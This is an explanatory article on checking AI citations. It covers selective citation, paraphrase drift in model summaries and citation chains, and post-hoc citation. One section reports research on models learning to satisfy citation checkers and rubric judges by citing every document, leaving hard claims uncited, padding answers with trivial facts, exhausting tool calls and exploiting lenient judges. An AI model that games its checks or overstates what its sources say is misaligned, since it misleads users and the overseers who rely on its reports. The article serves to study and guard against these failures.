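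Showing readers more of the text around a quotation helps when the missing evidence is close by. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives the example of a conservative German newspaper reporting a poll about the public broadcaster ARD. The newspaper wrote that only half of respondents thought the programmes were balanced and that 22% thought they leaned left, but it omitted the 19% who thought they were conservative. A reader who saw the full results would notice the omission immediately, just as a reader of the whole sentence about drug A would notice the older patients. More surrounding text can't help if the contrary evidence is in a different document, as it was for the reviews that cited one diet trial out of four.

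To reveal selective citation, a system can list the documents it found but didn't cite. The list should include each document's conclusion, because a long list of bare links is little use. In the *DeepTRACE* tests, You.com's research agent listed an average of 57 sources per answer and left about two thirds of them uncited. A list with conclusions would expose a model that had opened 19 negative trials and cited the positive one. A program could produce the list from the software's retrieval records, without asking the model. But the list wouldn't help if the search had never found the negative trials, which was the usual problem with GPT-5.6 Luna.

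### Closed collections and the open web

Researchers measure how complete a search was by dividing the number of relevant documents it found by the number that exist. They can get both numbers for a closed collection by examining every document. Venkit and colleagues mention BrowseComp-Plus, a test that gives research agents a fixed set of 100,000 web documents for this purpose. On the open web, nobody knows how many relevant documents exist. Running more searches may turn up more of them, but finding nothing new doesn't show that nothing is left, since the searches may all depend on the same index or the same wording.

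The correction that Xiao and colleagues propose for biased reading has the same limit. It predicts the score of every document in the collection, then adjusts the overall estimate according to how wrong the predictions were for the documents the agent opened, giving more weight to those the agent had been unlikely to open. For the public research agent, this reduced the average error from 0.57 to 0.23. Most of the gain came from the predictions, which had an error of 0.24 on their own and used nothing the agent read. With or without the adjustment, the method needs a list of all the documents. The adjustment also needs the probability that the agent would open each one.

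If the agent has no chance of reaching some of the documents, the method gives a range instead of a single estimate. Let $\rho$ be the share of documents out of reach and $\theta_+$ the average score of the rest. Since scores run from −1 to 1, the average for the whole collection, $\theta^*$, must satisfy

$$(1-\rho)\,\theta_+ - \rho \;\le\; \theta^* \;\le\; (1-\rho)\,\theta_+ + \rho$$

Suppose documents are scored from −1 (against a treatment) to 1 (for it), the documents within reach average 0.5, and 40% of the collection is out of reach. The true average could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.7, so the full collection might support the treatment or oppose it. On the open web, the share out of reach is unknown, and the range could be almost as wide as the scale.

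A complete search of a closed collection can still mislead. Xiao and colleagues count every document equally in their tests, so patients reported in two papers would count twice unless someone adjusted the weights. Greenberg suspected this kind of duplication in the beta amyloid literature. The collection may also be biased, because journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones. If the 19 negative studies had never been published, a perfect search of every journal would return only the false positive.

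A model can still make a claim about completeness that others can check if it names the collection it searched. "There is no evidence against this treatment" is a claim about everything that exists, but another person can test "These search terms, in this database on this date, returned 20 trials, of which one found a benefit" by repeating the search. Urlings and colleagues reported their search this way, giving the exact terms, the database and the date.

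## How does meaning change between a source and its paraphrase?

A model can find every relevant trial and still misinform the reader by changing the findings when it paraphrases them. Paraphrase drift is a change in a claim's strength, scope or meaning when someone restates it. The table gives invented examples of five common kinds. The last column shows the similarity ratio from approximate quote matching, where identical sentences score 1.

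| Change | Source | Paraphrase | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hedge disappears | Drug A probably reduces the risk of stroke in older patients | Drug A reduces the risk of stroke in older patients | 0.95 |
| The population widens | Drug A reduces the risk of stroke in older patients | Drug A reduces the risk of stroke in patients | 0.95 |
| An association becomes a cause | Drug A is associated with a lower risk of stroke in older patients | Drug A causes a lower risk of stroke in older patients | 0.83 |
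| A limit becomes a single figure | Drug A reduces the risk of stroke by up to 30% | Drug A reduces the risk of stroke by 30% | 0.90 |
| A near-synonym changes the meaning | Drug A reduces the incidence of stroke in older patients | Drug A reduces the prevalence of stroke in older patients | 0.90 |

A paraphrase that replaces "incidence" with "prevalence" changes the meaning from the number of new cases to the number of people living with the condition. The changes in real examples are often just as slight. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) describes a report that applies a finding about older people with type 2 diabetes to everyone with diabetes.

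### Why similarity scores miss the change

Each of these changes affects only a few words, so it barely changes the score from a measure that counts matching words. Other measures are designed to compare meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. BERTScore, a popular measure, compares two texts word by word in this way. This works well for harmless rewording, because "doctor" and "physician" get similar lists. But "must" and "may" also get similar lists, because they occur in similar sentences.

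Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, made 373 small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes. Nearly all of the words stayed the same, but each edit was meant to change the legal effect, for instance by turning "must" into "may". Baral then measured how far each score fell, as a share of the distance between an identical sentence and an unrelated one:

$$\frac{m(s,s)-m(s,s')}{m(s,s)-m(s,u)}$$

Here *m* is the score, *s* the original sentence, *s′* the edited one and *u* an unrelated sentence from the same statutes.

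| Measure | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore (one version) | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 2.2% |
| LaBSE, an embedding model | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek as a model judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 37.0% |
| Entailment model, both directions | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 67.0% |

The entailment model did best because it tests whether each sentence follows from the other, and a duty doesn't follow from a permission. But Baral warns that these edits resemble the examples that entailment models are trained on. The test also had no paraphrases that kept the meaning, so it doesn't show how often the model would reject a good one. Some edits were missed by nearly every measure. Across all 13, dropping a negation changed the score by 33% of its range on average, while swapping "insurer" and "insured" changed it by only 3.5%.

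*FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that BERTScore often gives high similarity scores to pairs of financial statements whose figures differ enough to change their meaning.

### Two figures about irrigation

A change in meaning matters more when later writers use the paraphrase as their source. For decades, researchers and policymakers have written that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of the fresh water that people withdraw. Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, collected 3,693 documents from 1966 to 2024 that made one of these claims or were cited for it, 768 for the food figure and 2,925 for the water figure. They recorded how each document worded the claim, what it cited and whether it had any data, then traced the citations between documents.

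Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for the figures provided original data. But about 30% of the documents in each network were the last link in a chain, which makes it look as if many people had established the number independently. In the food network, about 40% of citation paths ended in a document that didn't contain the claim, and another 40% ended in one that made the claim without data or a citation. In the water network, both shares were 30%. At least six documents cite a 2014 United Nations report for the 40% figure, but the report doesn't contain it.

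So roughly 60% to 80% of the paths end without data. The study's formula counts documents that lead to each kind of endpoint, and a document with several citations can lead to both, so the sum may count some twice. The total could also be too low, because 11% of paths ended in documents that the researchers couldn't obtain, and some of those may have no data either.

In 9% of the paths, a citation turned an uncertain claim into a firm one. One paper stated that irrigation accounts for 40% of global food production and cited a source that gave 40–45%. Other authors dropped "up to" or "approximately", or turned an upper limit into a lower one. In about 8% of paths, a firm claim became uncertain. Because the changes went both ways, authors seem less to have exaggerated than to have ignored whether the source gave a limit, an estimate or a measurement.

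Puy and colleagues found that some authors changed what the number measured, citing a source about water withdrawn for irrigation as evidence about water consumed, or the reverse. Withdrawn water includes water that later drains back into rivers and aquifers, where others can use it, while consumed water is no longer available. Withdrawing 70% of fresh water for irrigation may still leave plenty for cities and industry, whereas consuming that much would leave many river basins with little to spare. Another paper turned 40% of calories into 40% of food production, a broader term that can include livestock.

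The earliest source with data for the food figure is a book by L'vovich, translated from Russian in 1979. Its 40% was a forecast of the share of grain that irrigated land would have to supply by 2000, and didn't cover other crops. Only one document in the network cites the book.

The figures may not be far wrong. Puy and colleagues recalculated them from the available datasets and models. They put irrigation's share of wheat and maize between 18% and 50%, and below 40% in four out of five simulations. They put its share of water withdrawals between 45% and 90%, and rarely below 70%. The 40% figure is therefore probably too high and the 70% figure, if anything, too low. Readers who followed the citations would seldom have found the evidence for this.

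### A sound link in an unsupported chain

Suppose a model writes that irrigation takes 70% of the world's fresh water and quotes an article whose introduction contains that sentence. The model's citation passes every check: the article exists, the quotation matches and the text supports the claim. But if the article cites a report that never mentions the figure, neither source gives evidence for it.

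Meaning can also drift through a series of steps that each seem acceptable. "About 70% of water withdrawals" might become "70% of water withdrawals", then "70% of water use", and finally "70% of water consumption". A lenient judge could pass all three steps, because "use" can mean either withdrawal or consumption, and would see the problem only by comparing the last version with the original.

Serious errors accumulate too. Audits of scientific papers suggest that about one citation in twelve has no support from its source. If errors are independent, the chance that a chain of three citations contains at least one is

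$$1-\left(\tfrac{11}{12}\right)^3 \approx 0.23$$

In *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025) compared about 13 million citation sentences with the closest-matching finding in each cited paper. A program scored how well the two matched, from 1 to 5. Scores were lower when authors cited both the original paper and an intermediary that had cited it, and lower still when the intermediary had restated the original poorly. A low score can also come from a harmless summary, so the study is better evidence of this pattern than of how many citations mislead.

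The paper also describes a short 1980 letter about opioid use among hospital inpatients. Later publications had cited it more than 600 times by 2017, often as evidence that prescribing opioids was safe, but fewer than 20% of them mentioned the hospital setting. The resulting belief that addiction was rare contributed to the opioid epidemic.

AI systems can cite a source while relying on another text's paraphrase of it. *The Interface Is Downstream* (2026) describes an audit of 33 citations from one system. In 20 of them, the system credited a source but had taken all or part of the claim from an intermediate text, such as a synthesis that drew on a book. The reviewer could compare 15 of these with an excerpt from the credited source and found full support for only two. Of 12 citations to sources that the system had retrieved directly, six had full support. The sample is tiny, but a reader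 who assumed that the system had read what it cited would not notice the problem.

### How models summarize research

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of the following:

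- dropped the quantity or the specific group, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- used the present tense for a result, where a past-tense claim would apply only to the people studied
- recommended an action

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion. The table shows the percentage of summaries of those abstracts that had one, first when the prompt only requested a summary and then when it also included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

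| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee's main finding is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases, after subtracting the abstracts' own overgeneralization rate of 20%. Asking for accuracy made overgeneralization worse for every model in the table except Claude.

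They also compared the models' summaries of the full articles with ones that specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. The difference in shares is smaller than that ratio suggests. For example, if 30% of the specialists' summaries had a broad conclusion, about 68% of the models' would.

Many of these changes would hardly mislead anyone. Even changing "bariatric surgery was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as overgeneralization. Other changes are serious. One trial found that two doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option", which drops the doses and the duration and adds a claim of safety. The percentages measure how often models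 broaden the wording, so the share of harmful changes is presumably smaller.

The models in that study are old, but Belem, Wu and colleagues found a related problem in newer ones in *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026). They had models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, or rewrite them as news or for patients. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether the original or the new version expressed more certainty. When rewriting findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 56% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 46% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70%. Claude and Gemini mostly raised it, while GPT-5.4 more often lowered it.

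These rates include very slight changes. When Belem and colleagues counted only clear changes, the rates for news rewriting fell to between 4.3% and 15.6% in the five models they tested most fully. People also disagreed a lot about which of two sentences sounded more certain. The judge matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual did, but this is easier to do when individuals disagree so much.

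### Passing a text from model to model

Repeated paraphrasing can move a sentence further from its original meaning. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% were more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". For scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first round. The average semantic similarity to the original stayed high throughout.

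Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran longer chains, in which Gemini 3.0 Flash passed on the important parts of a text 100 times. They started with an invented news article about a library renovation and tracked 26 details, of which 8.8 survived on average. The city's name always survived, but a councilman's expectation that the budget would grow was lost. Half of the hedges and claims were gone after one step, and quotations lasted little longer. The text shrank from 195 words to about 50, yet its similarity score only fell to about 0.78.

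The same study found that models can also lower certainty when they paraphrase. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absurdly confident, and rated their assertiveness from 0 to 10. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4, so the tentative texts became firmer and the confident ones milder. Belem and colleagues' results partly fit this pattern. Models mostly raised the certainty of hedged sentences, but most models also raised certainty more often than they lowered it overall. Careful scientific claims tend to be hedged, so a pull towards the middle would still make many of them too strong.

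Users can't rely on simple settings or instructions to prevent changes in meaning. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions when they set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, but Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty at that setting. Telling models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty reduced changes in news rewriting from 64% to 42%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so they balanced out on average, but individual sentences could still be more or less certain than the source.

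### Rules for numbers and hedges

Software can compare details in a paraphrase with those in its source. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes rules for checking summaries of patient records. Numbers and units must match, and the program flags a summary that reports no evidence of pneumonia when the record shows treatment for it. Such rules need to allow for different ways of writing the same thing. The program in *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) accepts 1.9 billion dollars as equal to 1,900 million. Another AI system audited a sample of that program's results and agreed with 26 of 31 flags. Two of the five flags it rejected were for exact unit conversions.

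A number can also be real but describe a different result. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) labelled 256 numerical claims in papers by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did appear in the agent's files, but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A program that only searched the files for the number would accept 87–95% of these. The researchers' own program also compares the words around the number. People could trace 78 of the 85 claims it certified to the right result. But it certified only 23% of all claims, and people could trace more than half of the rest too, so a claim it doesn't certify needs a human check but isn't necessarily wrong.

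A rule that checked for ranges and for words such as "about", "up to" and "at least" would catch many of the irrigation estimates that were restated as facts. It would also flag harmless deletions of "about", and it would miss the change from withdrawals to consumption unless someone had listed that pair of words. Lists of hedging words can also miss changes in meaning. In another of Belem and colleagues' examples, a shadow on an X-ray that "could represent" pneumonia became a finding that the image "suggested". A simple list would pass this change because both versions contain a hedge, even though the new one is stronger.

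### Quotations, smaller claims and original sources

Showing the quotation beside the paraphrase lets a reader see, without opening the source, whether the paraphrase dropped a hedge or widened the population. This works only if the reader compares the two closely and the quotation includes the qualification. The comparison also can't reveal whether the source misreported earlier work. A quotation from the introduction of an irrigation paper would reproduce the 70% figure exactly, even if the paper had misreported it.

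Splitting a sentence into separate claims makes it easier to spot one altered detail among accurate ones. In their veterinary test, Kartáč and colleagues had a model divide 1,200 passages into 4,986 claims and check each against the quotations. A model also rated how much harm each claim could do if wrong, from 1 to 5. In the final score, a claim rated 5 counts about 50 times as much as one rated 1, so an unsupported drug dose matters far more than the wrong year for a study.

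Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also change its meaning. If a program divides "drug A lowers blood pressure in patients under 60" into "drug A lowers blood pressure" and "the patients were under 60", the first claim is too broad. Kartáč and colleagues give the model the preceding text so it can keep such context, but the model must still identify which context matters.

Only tracing a claim to its original source addresses changes made along a chain of citations. *SurveyGen-I* (2025) describes a system that looks for citations in the passages it retrieves. A model decides which of them point to an original contribution, and the system retrieves those papers' abstracts for the model to use. An abstract may omit the detail that changed, though, and many of the citation chains for the irrigation figures have no original source. Even a source with data may be weak. The most cited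 authority for both figures is Aquastat, a database run by the UN Food and Agriculture Organization. Its data on irrigated grain cover only 47 countries, none in Europe or the Americas, and have not been updated since 1995.

When tracing fails, the system can at least disclose that. *The Interface Is Downstream* proposes recording both the source that a citation credits and the text that supplied the claim. A reader would then know that the figure came from an article's introduction and that nobody had traced it further.

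### Does useful synthesis need paraphrase?

These remedies all stay close to the source, and critics can fairly object that people ask a model for help because they don't want a pile of quotations. A patient may need simpler words, and a comparison of ten trials may not appear in any of them. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had people rate answers, mostly by GPT-4, that ranged from copied extracts to free synthesis. As the answers moved towards synthesis, their perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200%, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50% and checking a citation took up to three times as long.

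Worledge and colleagues describe a useful middle position, in which a sentence may reword and shorten its sources but can't convey more than they do. This permits plenty of paraphrase but limits what can be cut, because deleting words can broaden a claim. Omitting a drug's brand name only makes a sentence less specific, whereas omitting "in patients under 60" extends the claim to patients aged 60 and over. A model can therefore simplify most of a sentence, as long as it keeps the words that limit the claim, such as the population, the hedge, the "up to" before a number and the exact quantity measured.

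Sometimes a synthesis should make a stronger claim than its sources do. Ten trials with the same tentative finding may together justify a firmer conclusion than any one of them could alone. The model should then present that conclusion as its own inference and cite each trial for what it found, so a reader can check the findings against the sources and judge the inference separately.

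## What happens when a model learns to satisfy the checker?

Most of the studies so far used checks to measure finished models, but developers also use them as rewards during training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score comes from a citation check, the model may learn to cite better sources. But the checker can mistakenly score a bad citation as highly as a good one, and training then reinforces both.

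Verifier evasion is output that passes a check without having the property that the check is supposed to detect. The model doesn't have to intend it. It can even happen without training, when a system writes many drafts and keeps the one with the best score. Suppose the available sources support no answer to a question, but each draft has a 5% chance of passing the check by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 64 drafts passes is

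$$1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 0.96$$

With a single draft, the check would nearly always warn the user, but with 64 drafts the user nearly always sees an answer that passed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that a scoring model placed a long, step-by-step solution in the top 0.2% of all responses, although the solution's final answer was wrong.

### How a score can rise while the answer gets worse

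The table gives invented answers to a question about drug A. Precision is the share of citations that help support their sentence, and recall is the share of sentences fully supported by their citations.

| Answer | Citations | Precision | Recall | Useful points with full support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten useful sentences with one citation each, seven of them right | 10 | 70% | 70% | 7 |
| The same sentences, with citations only for the four easiest | 4 | 100% | 40% | 4 |
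| The same sentences, each citing all five retrieved pages | 50 | 18% | 90% | 9 |
| Four trivial sentences, such as "Drug A is a medicine" | 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Ten sentences copied from a page about the manufacturer | 10 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

If the reward were precision alone, a model could raise its score from 70% to 100% by leaving the six hardest sentences uncited, though the number of supported points would fall from seven to four. A reward for recall alone would favour citing every page, and the reader would have to find the one useful page out of five. Rewarding both would discourage these habits, but the trivial and copied answers would still get perfect scores.

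Researchers have seen or anticipated all of these. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score for factual precision by repeating ten times that he is human. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses the term "citation hacking" for citing every retrieved document, and its training method penalises irrelevant citations. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) reports an extreme case from a related task, in which a model answers chemistry questions with software tools. When the reward counted necessary tool calls but ignored unnecessary ones, the model made 18.33 calls per question, though only 3.15 were needed. In 97% of attempts, it used all its allowed calls without giving an answer. Adding precision to the reward reduced the number of calls per question to about three.

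A model can also score well by changing the subject. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

### Early training on support

Software restricted GopherCite's output so that every quotation was verbatim, and a reward model trained on people's ratings scored its answers. When Menick and colleagues used the reward model to choose the best of 64 drafts, the share of answers that people rated plausible and supported rose from 50% to 80% on one set of factual questions.

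GopherCite answered TruthfulQA's misleading questions truthfully less often than the underlying Gopher model did with an ordinary prompt (22.4% against 31.0%), although its answers were more often informative (96.9% against 82.2%).

On questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, the share of answers that raters found plausible fell as the version of GopherCite trained by reinforcement learning chose from more drafts. One GopherCite answer explained that strawberries have their seeds on the outside because they are the only fruit that does. The quotation supported this, but raters didn't consider it a reasonable reply.

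In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) replaced the human ratings with automatic measures. They rewarded a small Llama 2 model for including the key points of a reference answer, and for citation recall and precision as judged by an entailment model. On the Reddit questions, recall rose from 49.7% to 60.9% and precision from 45.7% to 60.2%, while the share of key points included stayed at about 12%. But the same measures supplied both the rewards and the final scores, so we can't tell from these results how much the model learned to cite better and how much it learned to satisfy the entailment model.

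The researchers also tested the model on questions from a dataset they hadn't used in training. The share of supported sentences rose from 51.3% to 66.1%, again by an automatic measure. The answers shortened from an average of 3.4 sentences to 2.9, but the number of supported sentences per answer still rose from about 1.7 to 1.9, so the model wasn't just leaving out the hard sentences. A separate measure of factual accuracy hardly changed, from 83.5% to 83.8%.

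Rewarding only the citations made the answers less complete. On questions that ask for a list, the model found 12.6% of the correct items, down from 17.5%, and its citations didn't improve. Huang and colleagues also read 30 answers from the model they had trained with all the rewards. Nearly two thirds of the citation errors were misreadings of the cited passages, and almost a third were irrelevant citations. In some of those cases, the model seemed to have answered from memory and then added a citation.

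### A research agent with a citation reward

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, describe a research agent of that name that anyone can download. Its main reward came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. GPT-4.1 mini judged how well each report met them. An additional reward covered citations:

$$r_{\text{cit}} = 0.6\,\overline{F} + 0.4\,V$$

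Here *V* is the share of cited passages that exist in the system's records, which a fixed rule can check. The other term, $\overline{F}$, is the average score of the report's claims. For each claim with a citation, the judge rated support as 1, 0.5 or 0 and relevance as 1 or 0, and a formula combined the two:

$$\frac{2 \times \text{support} \times \text{relevance}}{\text{support} + \text{relevance}}$$

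A relevant passage that only partly supports its claim therefore earns 0.67. A report that cites only real but irrelevant passages would still earn 0.4 overall, because the passages exist.

During reinforcement learning, DR Tulu's citation precision rose from 65.3% to 90.5% and its citation recall from 51.6% to 71.6% on a test about scientific literature. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored that test, so the agent hadn't merely learned to satisfy GPT-4.1 mini. But the citation reward may not have caused much of the improvement. Shao and colleagues split a training run after 650 steps and continued it for another 650 with and without that reward. The overall scores on the same test, which include citation precision and recall, were 86.4 with the reward and 86.7 without it.

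A version of the agent that skipped the initial stage of imitating example reports earned a higher training reward than the standard version but did much worse on outside tests. Shao and colleagues suggest that it may have learned the training judge's preferences, though the tests also used different rubrics from those in training.

### Comparing the training judge with other judges

Researchers can detect this problem by having a second judge, which isn't used in training, grade the same answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps, using a stronger model from a different family. The warning sign is that the training judge's scores keep rising while the second judge's scores fall. A constant gap between the two might only mean that one judge is more lenient.

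In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used one model to judge answers to medical and science questions during training, and had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judge the answers separately. They took the criteria that the training judge had only just begun to mark as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

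An ordinary accuracy test would have given little warning of this. The judge, GPT-4o mini, had agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria when grading answers from before training. Training then steered the model towards the kinds of answer that the judge misgraded. The model's score on an outside medical test peaked after 200 steps and later fell by a quarter of what it had gained.

A better training judge helped a lot. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the panel rejected 15–21% of the new credits in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. GPT-4o mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often, but both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied claims as stated, or accepted statements that were only on a similar subject. Judges of citations make similar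 mistakes, so this result probably applies to them too.

Even a good judge can't make up for criteria that leave out something important. In one comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues, model judges that used the rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without rubrics preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

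### Has ordinary training taught models to invent references?

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested 15 downloadable models. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and the others had also been post-trained to act as assistants. When the prompt asked for citations, the estimated share of answers with fabricated citations rose from 35% to 75% in the post-trained models but hardly changed in the base models (12% to 10%).

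Naboulsi also trained a program to choose between answers by surface features, such as the number and format of their citations. It chose the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mostly because they had more citations. A reward that counted citations without looking them up would therefore favour the models that fabricate more.

This doesn't prove that rewards caused the fabrication. Naboulsi answers "possibly, but not proven", since post-trained models may simply be better at following an instruction to cite something. Most of the rise in fabrication had also already appeared by the end of the first stage of post-training, in which models imitate example answers and receive no reward. A proper test would be to train the same model with different rewards.

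### Fixed rules and model judges as targets

Developers can work out in advance what a fixed rule will wrongly accept. A rule that a reference must exist accepts a real paper on the wrong subject, and a rule that a quotation must match its source accepts one that starts just after the word "not". These gaps are large, but developers can add other checks for them. They can also use a rule as a requirement instead of a reward. GopherCite's software made misquotation impossible, so training had no misquotations to reinforce.

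A model judge can assess meaning, which rules can't, but nobody can list in advance all the wordings that will mislead it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares the two as rewards for solving mathematics problems. One small model judge had done well in ordinary accuracy tests, but after about 450 training iterations its scores diverged from those of GPT-4o, which served as the reference, and training eventually collapsed. A rule-based checker's scores stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout.

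Rule-based checks aren't always better to train against, even in mathematics. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that a strong model judge becomes very important when answers are harder to verify. Checking whether a source supports a claim is usually harder than checking a number, so citation training needs judges. But people can manipulate judges, so a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't show how well it resists manipulation.

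### Rewarding useful answers

One defence is to reward accuracy, detail and relevance together. Chen and colleagues used

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu q$$

where *F* is the number of correct claims, *T* is the total number of claims, and *q* is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set the weight of detail and relevance. The logarithm makes padding less worthwhile, because going from one correct claim to ten adds about nine times as much reward as going from 41 to 50.

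When Chen and colleagues rewarded only factual precision, precision rose by 24.7 percentage points, but the judge preferred the new answers only 43.5% of the time. With the full formula, precision rose by 23.1 points, the answers contained 23% more correct claims, and the judge preferred them more than half the time. The full formula therefore kept nearly all of the gain in precision without making the model less helpful.

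Other rewards target particular habits. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives a recall score of zero to any claim that lacks a needed citation, which removes the advantage of leaving hard claims uncited. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) requires each part of an answer to be necessary as well as correct. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) adds its citation reward only if the final answer is right.

If a system can decline to answer, its results should include the share of questions it attempts. GopherCite's rate of plausible and supported answers rose from 80% to 90% when it declined about 30% of one set of questions. Out of 100 questions, it would give about 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, instead of 80 and 20. That may be worthwhile, but the 90% figure alone doesn't show that users lose 17 good answers.

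### Keeping the audit independent

A measure can reveal verifier evasion only if developers don't use it to train models or to choose between them. If they train 20 versions and release the one with the best audit score, they are optimizing against the audit, just as a system optimizes against its checker when it picks the best of 64 drafts. Using an audit judge from another company helps, but models from different companies can share biases, such as rating too many claims as partially supported.

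The auditors' software should also retrieve each source itself, from the publisher or a saved copy, so that auditors can check the text around each quotation. GopherCite's reward model received only the quotation that GopherCite had chosen, so it couldn't penalize the system for leaving out a qualification in the next sentence.

People should then check a random sample of the claims that passed. If 5% of those claims are bad, the chance that a sample of 60 contains at least one is

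$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

If the auditors miss one bad claim in five, their chance of finding at least one falls to about 91%. Finding no bad claims in a sample of 60 suggests that the rate is below about 5%, though it may not be zero. If 1% of the claims were bad, a sample of 60 would include at least one 45% of the time, and the auditors would need to sample about 300 claims to raise that to 95%.

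Finding out whether training has made the problem worse takes more work. Auditors would need about 435 claims from before training and another 435 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. They also need to read some complete answers alongside the questions, because a sample of claims that passed the checker can't include the difficult claims that the model has learned not to make.

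## Can checked evidence show how a model reached its answer?

A citation can be real, fully support its claim and fairly represent the rest of the evidence even if the model answered from what it learned in training and then picked a source that agreed. This is post-rationalization, and models have plenty of opportunity for it. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) reports a test in which two models had no access to documents when they answered 3,869 questions meant for search agents. DeepSeek got 36.7% right and Qwen3-32B got 18.6%.

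A model that searches doesn't necessarily get its answer from the search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes agents that searched mostly to find support for their own guesses. When a search returned evidence for the right answer, the four tested models used it within the next three rounds in only 25–32% of cases.

### How a model attaches a citation

*How Do LLMs Cite?* examines what inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small downloadable model, leads it to cite a source. The researchers asked each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones made the model add a citation. One important signal came from a name that appeared in both the document and the question, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital. The model's internal representation of the answer mattered less.

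The researchers also amplified the parts of the network involved in citing by 20%. The model then added over 90% of the citations it had been missing, and its answers stayed about as accurate. In this model, citations seem to come largely from a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. However, each question asked for a single fact, and larger models may work differently.

### Planting words in the wrong source

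Adding an irrelevant document shouldn't change a faithful citation as long as the answer stays the same. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer with citations.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films. The researchers added the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and asked again. The model gave the same answer and now cited the Nixon passage as well.

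The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from an unrelated question. The rate was 57% when the passage was relevant but the model hadn't cited it before, and 55% when the model had cited it for a different statement.

Wallat and colleagues summarize this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. That figure is how often one model cited a planted phrase in the condition where this happened most, excluding the roughly one third of cases in which the new answer no longer contained the phrase. It is not the share of ordinary citations that a model adds after the fact. Some altered passages may also have helped the model. When given only an altered passage that it had cited, the model produced the same statement 14–21% of the time.

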